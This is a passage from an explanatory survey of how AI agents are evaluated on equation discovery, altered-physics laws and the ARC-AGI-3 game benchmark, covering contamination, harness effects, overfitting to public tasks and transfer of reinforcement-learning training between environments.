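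The program receives 256 temperature readings from different places and times, along with the starting temperature, the conditions at the ends and any outside heating. It also receives a library of candidate equations, but is not told which one is right or what the value of *D* is. Some candidates are "fractional" equations, in which the current change depends on the system's whole history. The program must choose an equation, estimate its coefficients and compute the temperature everywhere in the rod for the whole period.

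The evaluator compares this solution, *û*, with a reference solution, *u**:

*E* = ‖*û* − *u**‖ / ‖*u**‖

The bars stand for the size of a solution, the square root of the sum of its squared values across the evaluation grid. The evaluator calculates *E* once over all times together and once at the final time, and neither value may exceed 0.2%. One template has a tolerance of 5% because its reference solution is less accurate. The program must also reproduce the starting and boundary conditions and stay within limits on time and memory.

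This threshold is strict. In the rod example, the true solution is e^(−0.1π²*t*) · sin(π*x*). If a program estimates *D* as 0.101, its solution is off by about 1% at *t* = 1 and it fails. An estimate of 0.1001 reduces the error to about 0.1%, and the program passes.

The evaluator grades only the solution, so a program gets no credit for naming the correct equation if its solution is inaccurate. Passing also doesn't prove that the program found the true coefficients, because others may fit the data equally well.

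### How agents develop their programs

The agent writes its program without ever seeing the hidden test cases. During development, it can try the program on training cases and submit it for up to 30 validation scores. Development takes place in three separate runs, each covering a different group of problems and limited to two hours and 400 model calls. The evaluator then freezes the programs and runs them on the hidden cases.

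Lu and colleagues compared three ways of writing the programs:

- In a single run, the model writes each program in one response and can't test or repair it.
- With a native harness, the model works in its developer's own coding tool, which is Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's.
- With RSI-PDE, the researchers' own harness, the agent substitutes an approximate solution into each candidate equation, checks how nearly the two sides balance, and keeps up to five candidates for further tests. It saves improvements to its program, instructions and notes for the next round. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, though the model itself doesn't change.

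### What Full and Hard-OOD hold out

In the Full setting, each of the 42 templates supplies one training case, one validation case and five hidden test cases, for a total of 210 tests. A secret seed determines the test cases, and the measurements contain no noise. Full therefore tests the agent on new instances of templates it has practised on.

Hard-OOD tests the agent on cases that are out-of-distribution relative to the development cases. The agent practises on 20 templates, with one training case and one validation case from each. Of the 278 hidden test cases, 188 come from 19 templates that were absent from development. The other 90 come from familiar templates, but with a coefficient in the half of its range that development left out. If *D* could lie between 0.1 and 0.5, for instance, the practice cases might use values below 0.3 and the test cases values above 0.3. Two familiar templates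 have no identifiable coefficient to shift, so they supply no test cases. All measurements contain 1% noise.

The task instructions disclose both kinds of change to the agent. The library also still lists the equations for the unseen templates, so the agent can write solvers for them without practice cases. An unseen template may share its equation with a template the agent has practised on. Three of the 42 templates, for example, are versions of the one-dimensional Poisson equation.

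A feasibility filter, whose rules depend on the problem, also discards some of the generated Hard-OOD cases. Lu and colleagues don't report how many it discards, so readers can't bound the scores for the full range of cases.

### Results for unseen templates and shifted coefficients

The table shows the share of hidden cases that each model's programs passed.

| Model | Development | Full | Unseen templates | Shifted coefficients |
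|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Single run | 31.5% | 46.8% | 50.0% |
| Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 91.9% | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | RSI-PDE | 93.3% | 87.8% | 98.9% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Single run | 28.1% | 31.9% | 48.9% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | 87.1% | 71.3% | 100% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | RSI-PDE | 89.0% | 78.7% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 | Single run | 37.0% | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| GPT-6.1 | Codex | 90.0% | 93.1% | 95.6% |
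| GPT-6.1 | RSI-PDE | 91.9% | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Single run | 18.2% | 17.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 45.2% | 23.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | RSI-PDE | 49.5% | 30.3% | 50.0% |

With either harness, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 passed at least 93% of the cases with shifted coefficients, so their programs evidently did not depend on the coefficient values in the practice cases. GPT-5.5 passed at most half of the shifted cases, but it also passed only about half of the Full cases, so the shift may not have caused its failures.

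With a harness, all four models did worse on unseen templates than on shifted coefficients. Their programs may have been partly fitted to the practised templates, or the unseen templates may just have been harder. The single-run programs are a rough control, because the models could not tune them on practice cases. If tuning had helped equally with all templates, each model should have improved about as much on the unseen templates as on the familiar ones.

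Moving from a single run to Codex raised GPT-5.5's score by 31 points on shifted coefficients but only 6 on unseen templates. Sonnet 5.5 gained 51 and 39 points respectively, Opus 5.5 gained 43 and 39, and GPT-6.1 gained 43 and 46. GPT-5.5's development work therefore seems to have helped mainly with templates it could practise on, while GPT-6.1's helped just as much with the others. Most of these comparisons come from one harness run per model, so only the difference between GPT-5.5's two gains is large enough to take seriously.

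### Why Full and Hard-OOD scores don't give a generalisation gap

Averaged over the four models, single-run programs passed 28.7% of the Full cases and 37.2% of the Hard-OOD cases. The two sets contain different problems, so the difference of −8.5 points is not a meaningful generalisation gap and does not show that the programs worked better on unfamiliar problems.

Full gives 42 templates equal weight. Hard-OOD uses only 39, with about ten cases for each unseen template and about five for each familiar one with a shifted coefficient. This difference in weighting can change the score of the same program. For example, a program that solves every case from one template and none from another scores 50% with five cases from each, but 67% with ten from the first and five from the second. The filter and the added noise change the set further.

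Some single-run programs also failed by returning no solution. Opus 5.5's programs returned a solution for only 133 of the 278 Hard-OOD cases, and all 133 passed. Its score therefore depended on how many cases the working parts of its code happened to handle.

With the native harnesses, the average instead fell from 78.6% on Full to 72.9% on Hard-OOD. That 5.7-point drop isn't a generalisation gap either. To measure the effect of shifted coefficients, researchers could run the same frozen programs on new cases with the same templates, noise and filter, but with coefficients from the practised half of the range. To measure the effect of unseen templates, they could swap the familiar and unseen templates and repeat the development.

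### How much the small differences mean

On Full, RSI-PDE passed more cases than the native harness with every model, by 3, 9, 4 and 4 out of 210. Each result comes from a single run, except for Opus 5.5 with Claude Code, which Lu and colleagues ran three times. It passed between 187 and 198 cases, a range wider than any of the four margins.

In the paper's earlier runs, the native harnesses passed 199 cases with GPT-6.1 and 193 with Sonnet 5.5, again more than RSI-PDE's 193 and 187 with the same models. Such differences may arise partly because each template supplies five tests, so a fault in one solver can make five cases fail at once.

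On Hard-OOD, RSI-PDE's margins were 9 cases with Opus 5.5, 21 with GPT-5.5, 14 with Sonnet 5.5 and none with GPT-6.1. Nobody has repeated these runs, so it is unclear how much the results normally vary. A third setting, Noisy, adds random errors half as large as the signal to the measurements. There, Opus 5.5 passed 120 of 160 cases with RSI-PDE and 76 with Claude Code, a margin probably too large to be chance.

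Across three settings and four models, RSI-PDE won eleven comparisons and tied one. This is weaker evidence that it is the better harness than it would normally be, because the benchmark's maintainers had looked at results while making design choices, including rules for how to use the known physical functions. The agents never saw their hidden scores, but the people designing RSI-PDE could have unintentionally fitted it to the benchmark. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the results as developmental. A fairer comparison would run both harnesses several times on a new secret set of problems.

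### New to development but familiar from textbooks

The templates use well-known equations, such as those for heat, waves, fluid flow and electromagnetism. The pretraining data for all four models will have included these equations and standard ways to solve them, so the cases are new only in the sense that they were not used during development.

The test therefore mainly detects overfitted solvers. A program that assumed *D* was below 0.3, or that could handle only the 20 practised templates, would lose many points on Hard-OOD. GPT-6.1 scored 93% on unseen templates, which is good evidence that its program was not so narrow. Memorised answers can't explain the score, because each hidden case has its own data and coefficients. But the result doesn't show that GPT-6.1 could identify an equation it had never read about. Testing that requires laws that are not in textbooks.

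### LLM-SRBench: rearranged and invented equations

Equation discovery systems look for a formula that fits a table of measurements. Researchers have often tested them on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, but a language model can recite many of these equations from the variable names alone. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent such recitation in two ways in *LLM-SRBench*.

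The first was to rearrange the formulas. The average energy of an oscillator, for example, is

*E* = ¼ *m*(ω² + ω₀²)*x*²

where *m* is the mass, *x* the amplitude, ω the driving frequency and ω₀ the natural frequency. Instead of asking for the energy, the benchmark asks for the mass:

*m* = 4*E* / [(ω² + ω₀²)*x*²]

Swapping variables in this way turned the 100 equations into 471 candidates. Algebra software couldn't solve 53 of them for the new variable, which left 418. Shojaee and colleagues then removed 307 formulas that were much longer than the originals. The remaining 111 make up LSR-Transform, so it covers only about a quarter of the possible rearrangements.

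The second method was to invent equations. LSR-Synth has 128 problems from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science that combine familiar terms with made-up ones. In an equation for a chemical reaction's rate, for instance, the familiar term might be proportional to the square of a concentration *A*, and the made-up term might be sin(√*A*). The researchers checked that a numerical solver could handle each equation, and rejected solutions that diverged or stayed constant. GPT-4o judged whether the equations were novel, and two experts judged whether they were plausible.

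The best system solved 31.5% of the rearranged problems. On the 128 invented problems, the best system solved only about 14%. The paper gives 28.1% as the best result on the invented problems, but that figure comes from the 25 in materials science. These systems used older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B.

The systems also did worse on rearranged formulas than on original Feynman formulas of the same length. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that length is not necessarily what makes the rearranged problems hard. The systems could have done better on the originals because they recalled them, but formulas of equal length may not be equally hard. For instance, solving the oscillator equation for ω produces the square root of a difference, which may be harder to find from data than a product.

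### Solving the rearranged problems without data

A more direct check for recall is to withhold the measurements. Shojaee and colleagues gave models only the description of each problem, and GPT-4o-mini still solved 7.2% of the rearranged ones. They had tried to exclude problems that Llama-3.1-8B could solve from the description alone, but it solved 3.6% in the final test, so their screening missed a few.

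*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) repeated this check with newer models. o4-mini solved 34.2% and GPT-4.1 solved 35.1%, both higher than the best result in the original study, where the systems could use the data. Even when a known law is rearranged, a capable model can evidently work out the answer without any measurements.

In the oscillator problem, o4-mini started from the standard expression for the energy, averaged it over one cycle and solved for the mass. This takes recall and some reasoning, but no discovery from data. A high score on LSR-Transform is therefore poor evidence that a system can find an unknown law. The invented equations seem harder to solve without data. GPT-4o-mini solved a few physics problems that way and the other two original models solved none, but all three models are weak by current standards.

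### NewtonBench: changing the laws themselves

Zheng and colleagues changed the laws so that the textbook answer would be wrong. They started with 12 laws and altered each in steps, as in this series for gravity:

| Version | Law |
|---|---|
| Original | *F* = *G* · *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| Easy | *F* = *G*′ · *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*^1.5 |
| Medium | *F* = *G*′ · (*m*₁*m*₂)² / *r*^1.5 |
| Hard | *F* = *G*′ · (*m*₁ + *m*₂)² / *r*^1.5 |

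The new constant *G*′ has different units from *G*, so both sides of the equation still have units of force. Each of the 12 laws has three such series, which gives 108 altered laws.

The agent has to find the law by experiment. It chooses inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and a simulator returns the result. It has ten rounds of up to 20 measurements. In the simplest of three settings, the simulator returns the output of the hidden law directly. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system. Each of the 108 laws is tested in all three settings, which makes 324 tasks.

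One such system sends a sound pulse through a gas towards a wall at distance *d* and returns the time *t* until the echo arrives. Because *t* = 2*d*/*v*, where *v* is the speed of sound, the agent can calculate *v* = 2*d*/*t*. It then has to find out how *v* depends on the gas and its temperature.

Zheng and colleagues use the same idea to argue that every task is solvable. The agent can always choose inputs that reach the hidden law and reverse the known equations to recover the law's output. The law has a finite number of possible forms, so the agent can identify it by comparing each form with the measurements, provided that some finite set of measurements distinguishes all the forms and fixes their constants.

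The proof is valid, but it assumes that such a set of measurements exists. It also requires noise-free data and doesn't show that 200 measurements are enough. In practice, even the smallest amount of noise tested lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12% to 16%.

### NewtonBench scores

A task counts as solved if the agent's formula has the same mathematical form as the hidden law, whatever the values of the constants. A language model judges this, and it agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time. The table shows averages over four runs, in which the models could not run code.

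| Model | Easy law, direct | Hard law, direct | Easy law, complex system | Hard law, complex system | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 72.9% | 40.3% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 69.4% | 62.5% | 16.7% | 65.4% |
| o4-mini | 88.9% | 52.8% | 47.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 5.8% |

These are 2025 models and later ones may do better, but the table still shows where the difficulty lies. GPT-5 found 87.5% of the hard laws when it could measure them directly but only 40.3% when they were part of a complex system. The laws were equally unfamiliar in both settings, so the 47-point drop must come from the more complicated experiment.

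Without data, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and the open model Nemotron Ultra solved none of the NewtonBench tasks, even with a hint that the law was altered. In one gravity problem, GPT-4.1 guessed that the force falls with the cube of the distance, but the actual law squares the product of the masses and divides by the distance to the power of 1.5. NewtonBench was therefore much better than LSR-Transform at preventing models from answering from memory.

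That protection may not last, because Zheng and colleagues have published all the altered laws and a later model could memorise them. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) still uses the benchmark, with each Gemini model attempting all 324 tasks three times. Repeating the no-data test on each new model would show whether it has learned the published laws.

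Some wrong answers on NewtonBench look like recall. In one task, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find an altered law for the heat needed to warm an object. The textbook law is *Q* = *mc*Δ*T*, where *m* is mass, *c* is the material's heat capacity and Δ*T* is the rise in temperature. The model ran code to compare this law with its measurements, and the ratio between them, which should have been constant, ranged from about 3 to over 1,000. After several other simple formulas also failed, the model ran out of turns and submitted the textbook law. It had already correctly rejected this law, so it submitted it as a fallback and not because it had overlooked the evidence.

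### Whether altered physics is also harder

NewtonBench can't show whether an agent fails because it relies on familiar physics or because the altered law is harder. Under its rules, each change should make the law more complex, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their difficulty levels combine complexity with unfamiliarity. The benchmark also has no unaltered laws for comparison. A few changes seem to make a law simpler, though, such as an altered gravity law that leaves out the second mass.

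*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs each original law with an altered one and gives agents the same inputs and experiments for both, so the results can be compared directly. One collection has 20 classic laws. The other has 24 relationships from papers published between April 30 and September 15, 2026, chosen to postdate the models' training data. The table shows how often nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, found the exact formula from a fixed set of four observations.

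| Collection | Original laws | Altered laws |
|---|---|---|
| Classic laws | 58.6% | 0% |
| Relationships from new papers | 21.3% | 8.9% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar knowledge may keep models from accepting the altered laws. This isn't the whole explanation, because the second row shows that alterations also cut success by more than half on relationships from the new papers, which the models should not have been able to memorise. The changes probably made the formulas harder to find, since they include extra nonlinear terms and interactions between inputs.

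The new papers provide a rough control for that added difficulty. If the changes had made the classic laws harder to the same degree, the models would have found about 25% of the altered versions. They found none, which suggests that familiarity also matters. Four observations may be enough to recognise a known law but too few to work out an unfamiliar one, so part of the high score on classic laws may reflect recognition. The models did little better when they could choose their own experiments. The best model found the altered classic law in only 1.7% of its attempts.

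Pairing familiar laws with altered ones doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) also uses matched familiar and altered worlds, with neutral variable names so that the prompt doesn't reveal which law is involved. It warns that the matched cases may not be equally difficult. It also reports flaws in two of its six problem families. One contained an unintended conserved quantity, and the other had too little data to confirm the planned contrast. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) includes both tasks with real data and simulated worlds with invented equations. Zhao and colleagues point out that the two settings use different observations and scoring, so a difference in results can't be attributed to the laws alone.

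Recovering an altered formula is also only part of scientific discovery. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticises benchmarks that shift the parameters of a known law and give the agent the relevant variables, because they leave out the conceptual work. Its own simulated worlds include hidden types of particle, forces that change over time and extra dimensions, so an agent may have to work out what exists before it can look for a formula. This makes textbook recall less useful, but it also makes the task so much harder that comparing results with those on ordinary physics would reveal little about memorisation.

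## Game agents tested on environments unlike the published ones

An altered law of physics still resembles the original, so a model's background knowledge can help or mislead it. Game designers have more freedom because they can invent the rules, the goal and the look of each world. The ARC Prize Foundation did this in ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games without instructions. It published 25, kept 110 private, and designed the private games to be unlike the published ones.

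### How the games and the scoring work

In *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells on each turn, in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so the agent can think for as long as it likes. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win, so it has to find out by trying things. The first level is easy and introduces the basic rules, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

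The games contain no words, numbers, familiar symbols or conventions such as green meaning "go". They rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes the ideas that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals.

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, then

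level score = (*h* / *a*)²

If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 actions scores (20/40)² = 25%, and one that takes 80 actions scores about 6%. Thinking and running code don't count as actions. An agent that beats the baseline earns a small, capped bonus. To save money, the foundation stops a run once the agent has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. Suppose an agent matches the human baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on level 3, which earns a quarter of that level's credit, and never finishes level 4. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 25%. An agent that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on each one also scores 25%, so the total alone can't show whether an agent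 failed to finish levels or finished them slowly.

### Checks for novelty, luck and solvability

The foundation considers two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than their two separate solutions joined together. This check catches near-duplicates but allows a good deal of overlap. For example, if each game's own solution takes 200 lines, the pair fails only if a program of 200 lines or fewer can solve both. If the two solutions share three-quarters of their code, a joint program needs about 250 lines, so the pair passes.

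The foundation also checks that its games are hard to win by pressing buttons at random. A random player must not beat any level in a run of up to 50,000 actions, or any level after the first in a run of a million. For a more precise estimate, a program maps the positions a player can reach and the moves between them, then calculates limits on the chance of a random win. The foundation accepts a level if that chance is no more than 1 in 10,000. The chance is 1 in 355 for the first level of the public game LS20, but the foundation tolerates lucky wins on introductory levels because they count the least.

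These checks rule out blind luck but not systematic search. In a trial competition in 2025, the top entry learned to predict which actions would change the screen and used those predictions to search for a winning combination. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The leading language models scored under 1% when the full benchmark appeared the following March, though on different games.

As a last check, ten members of the public try each game, and at least two must independently complete every level on their first attempt. So when the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each game, and a typical person might fail several. The baseline for a level is the middle result among the people who finished it, for example the third-best of five, so people who got stuck don't affect it.

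This rule keeps only games that people can solve. The foundation tested 414 candidate games, and the three sets contain 135. Selecting games with human testers avoids favouring agents that work like a particular solver program, but the scores apply only to games that suit human intuition.

### Private games that are both different and harder

The 110 private games form a semi-private set and a fully private set, each with 55 games. The foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private set. These models run on their developers' servers, so there is a small risk that the games leak. The foundation uses the fully private set for its official competition and shares it with very few partners.

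The foundation describes both private sets as out-of-distribution relative to the public games, because they contain a wider range of rules with little overlap. In the order of splits described earlier, they are unseen environments with a familiar interface. The grid, buttons and progression of levels stay the same, so an agent prepared for this format has an advantage on the private games too.

The private games are also significantly harder, both for people and for AI, so a drop from public to private scores is hard to interpret. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones in July 2026. The model may have seen the public games in training, or the private games may have been harder for it. Comparing the agent with people corrects for levels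 that take more moves, but not for levels the agent can't solve.

A third group of games would separate the two explanations. If the foundation had made 50 easy games and published a random half, the two halves would be equally hard on average. A model that did better on the published half would probably have benefited from exposure. A further drop from the unpublished half to the harder private games would then reflect the private games' difficulty and unfamiliar rules.

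### Task-specific and domain-specific overfitting

The foundation distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting occurs when developers use their knowledge of the public games to train a model or adjust a harness, then test on the same games. Domain-specific overfitting occurs when they prepare a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training it on millions of lookalike games or writing strategies for such games into the harness.

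The foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying recorded human actions, to show how little a public score can mean. It works for the same reason as the script that repeated recorded clicks on OSWorld. The foundation therefore keeps public scores off its official leaderboard.

Hidden games expose this kind of replay but not domain-specific overfitting, since a system trained on similar games may do well on hidden games of the same format. This is the same problem as training on a benchmark's generator, except that developers have to write the generator themselves. To address it, the foundation limits its official leaderboard to general-purpose models that nobody has specially prepared, and gives them all the same short prompt. But it can't inspect a company's training data, so it can enforce the rule against special preparation only for the harness.

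The foundation supports its policy with an experiment from before the launch. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model run Python code to search and reorganise its record of past moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it, but on BP35 the model scored 0% in both cases.

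The foundation concludes that the gains from such harnesses on seen games don't carry over to unseen ones. BP35 supports that conclusion, but TR87 contradicts it, because it wasn't among the three games used to build the harness either. A better explanation is that the harness removed the main obstacle in TR87 but not in BP35, probably the difficulty of keeping track of a long game. The two results also show that a score of 0% can have different causes, since Opus 4.6 could evidently work out TR87's rules once it had better access to its own history.

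### What Gemini 3's colour names reveal

The foundation believes that developers have already trained models on material resembling its two earlier benchmarks, deliberately or not. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Yet in its reasoning it wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that represent those numbers in ARC-AGI's displays.

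This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC-AGI material and recognised the format. A model picking at random from the ten colours would match both numbers to the right colours about once in 90 tries, and a model not trained on ARC-AGI material would be unlikely to mention colours.

The example is much weaker evidence about the score. The model could have learned the colours from the public puzzles, and knowing them doesn't solve a hidden puzzle. The example doesn't show that Gemini had seen any private puzzle, that Google had generated lookalikes, or that recognising the format made the model more accurate. Researchers could test the last point by swapping the numbers, so that every 3 becomes a 7 and so on. The puzzles would be logically identical, so a lower score would suggest that the model depended on the familiar coding.

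The evidence also concerns ARC-AGI-2 rather than the games. But it helps explain why the foundation wanted private games unlike anything public, since practising on generated lookalikes helps most when the hidden tasks resemble the public ones.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the semi-private leaderboard with 0.50%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok-4.20 with 0.10%. By November, models scored between 70% and 100%, depending on the setup.

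The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November results come from Mowshowitz (2026). *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize on GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

| Month | Model | Setup | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.50% |
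| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Adapted | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Probably semi-private | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted | Probably semi-private | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | Probably semi-private | 79% |

The November scores are probably for the semi-private games, because ARC Prize verified GPT-6.2 Astra's results and its policy excludes public scores from the official leaderboard. Another November figure is for the 25 public games, which are easier and have been available since March. On these, GPT-6.2 Astra used 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026).

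Overfitting to the public games can't explain a score near 100% on 55 harder games with different rules. There is also almost no drop in score, so it matters less here that the effects of difficulty and novelty can't be separated.

ARC Prize has written that the games "can't be memorized" because of its hidden set, but this holds only while the set stays hidden. Since March, ARC Prize has been sending the semi-private games to several companies' servers. Nobody has reported a leak. Testing on the fully private set would be the natural way to check for one, but running a commercial model on that set would expose its games to the same risk.

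Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, which would fit everything in the table, including the jump from 7.78% to 62.7% between July and September. A specialised system can do well on hidden games. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source entry that runs offline. Researchers could look for such training in commercial models by presenting the private games in another format, such as a list of objects with coordinates, and checking whether people's and models' scores fall by the same amount.

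The notes GPT-6 Astra wrote while playing are some evidence that it was working out the rules. ARC Prize found that it described each game as a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the position. In the game S5I5, it noted the current level, the direction of a central hub and the lengths of several mechanisms. It would not need such notes to replay memorised moves. The critic Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI systems need explicit models of this kind, welcomed the finding in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but said the key open question was how robust the ability is.

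### Whether an adapted harness is overfitting

GPT-6 Astra's two September scores differ because of the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness discards a model's reasoning after each move, except for the notes the model saves. The adapted version, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. It also uses compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model can continue.

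| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapted | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

With the adapted harness, effort level made almost no difference. With the standard one, the score rose steadily with effort while the cost fell, because the model solved the games in fewer moves. This suggests that the standard harness makes the model repeat reasoning it has already done, and that more effort on each move partly compensates. The scoring formula enlarges the effect, since an agent that finished every level but took 26% more actions than the baseline on each would score about 63%.

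OpenAI had already argued for the adapted harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Retained reasoning and compaction are settings in its ordinary API, and both help in any long task. In the game CD82, no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings on. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9%.

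Three days later, Constantin (2026) attributed the score to the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The harness does explain the difference between the two September scores, since the model was the same. But its settings can't bring every model to 99.9%. Even if they tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's higher, public score of 13.33%, it would reach only 40%. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra also scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the semi-private games.

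The adapted harness looks like ordinary engineering. It improved the score on hidden games, so it isn't a case of overfitting in the sense used so far, and ARC Prize says it contains no strategies for playing them. The foundation also predicted in April that general ideas from harness research would end up inside commercial models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning.

The foundation still has good reasons to report the standard score separately, because it wants to compare models under identical conditions and adapters may differ between companies. Fable 5.2's 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% can be compared in this way, but these results include no Fable 5.2 score comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%. Identical conditions can still favour some models, because those that take good notes do better in the standard harness. For someone choosing a model for long tasks, the relevant score is the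 one obtained with the settings they intend to use.

### Coding agents that complete every public game

Other developers have built much more elaborate harnesses. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, asked which parts of such a harness matter. The study ran OpenAI's coding tool Codex on the 25 public games in four versions:

- The textual version keeps a written description of how the game works.
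- The executable version must also write the game's rules as a program and use it for planning.
- The simplification version receives extra prompts to replace special cases in that program with shared rules.
- The verification version must also replay its past moves in the program and check that every predicted screen matches the recorded one.

Comparing a program's predictions with the recorded screens is a small-scale test of overfitting. A mismatch shows that the program models the game incorrectly, but a program whose predictions match may still be wrong about situations the agent hasn't met.

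Rodionov tested each version once per game with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of effort. The verification version always came first, though sometimes narrowly and at a much higher cost. Requiring a program didn't always help, since the textual version beat the executable one in both tests with GPT-5.5. Using a stronger model or more effort often made more difference than the choice of version.

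With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the textual version completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The verification version scored about 99% and used less than half as many actions as the baseline. In the standard setup, the same model scored 13.33% on the same 25 games. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the difference, because they would have been available to the model in both setups. The persistent files, the ability to run code and the continuous conversation are more plausible causes.

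These results don't show how the agents would do on unfamiliar games. Rodionov notes that GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games and that nobody had tested the agents on hidden ones, so the study shows only that the public set is saturated. The foundation's definition of task-specific overfitting covers any harness built by someone who knows the public games and then tested on them, even if it contains no tricks for particular games.

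Zeng and colleagues report similar public scores for their harness Schema, which also has the model write each game's rules as a program. Schema reached 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. They reran every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or more effort, and kept the better result. This can only raise the total, so a single run would probably have scored somewhat lower.

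Rodionov also describes an ARC Prize analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which shows more clearly how models fail without such help. In some runs, the model identified what an action did but didn't work out the general rule. In others, it treated the game like a familiar one and applied the wrong ideas, or completed an early level without learning anything that helped on the next. Treating a new game like a familiar one resembles the error of models that apply textbook laws to altered physics.

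### Training in one environment and testing in others

If a model scored well because it had practised on similar games, its usefulness elsewhere would depend on how well that practice transfers. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this transfer for two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained each model by reinforcement learning in one of five environments at a time, then tested it in all five.

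The environments differ in subject and interface. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and in SearchQA the agent answers questions using a search engine. TextCraft is a crafting game based on Minecraft, ALFWorld is the simulated household described earlier, and BabyAI is a simple grid world. The table shows the larger model's scores, averaged over eight attempts at each task.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
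|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 |

The larger model gained an average of 41 points in its training environment, and the smaller one gained 51. In the other four environments, they gained an average of only 3.44 and 3.32 points, respectively. Testing only in the training environment would therefore have overstated the general improvement by more than ten times.

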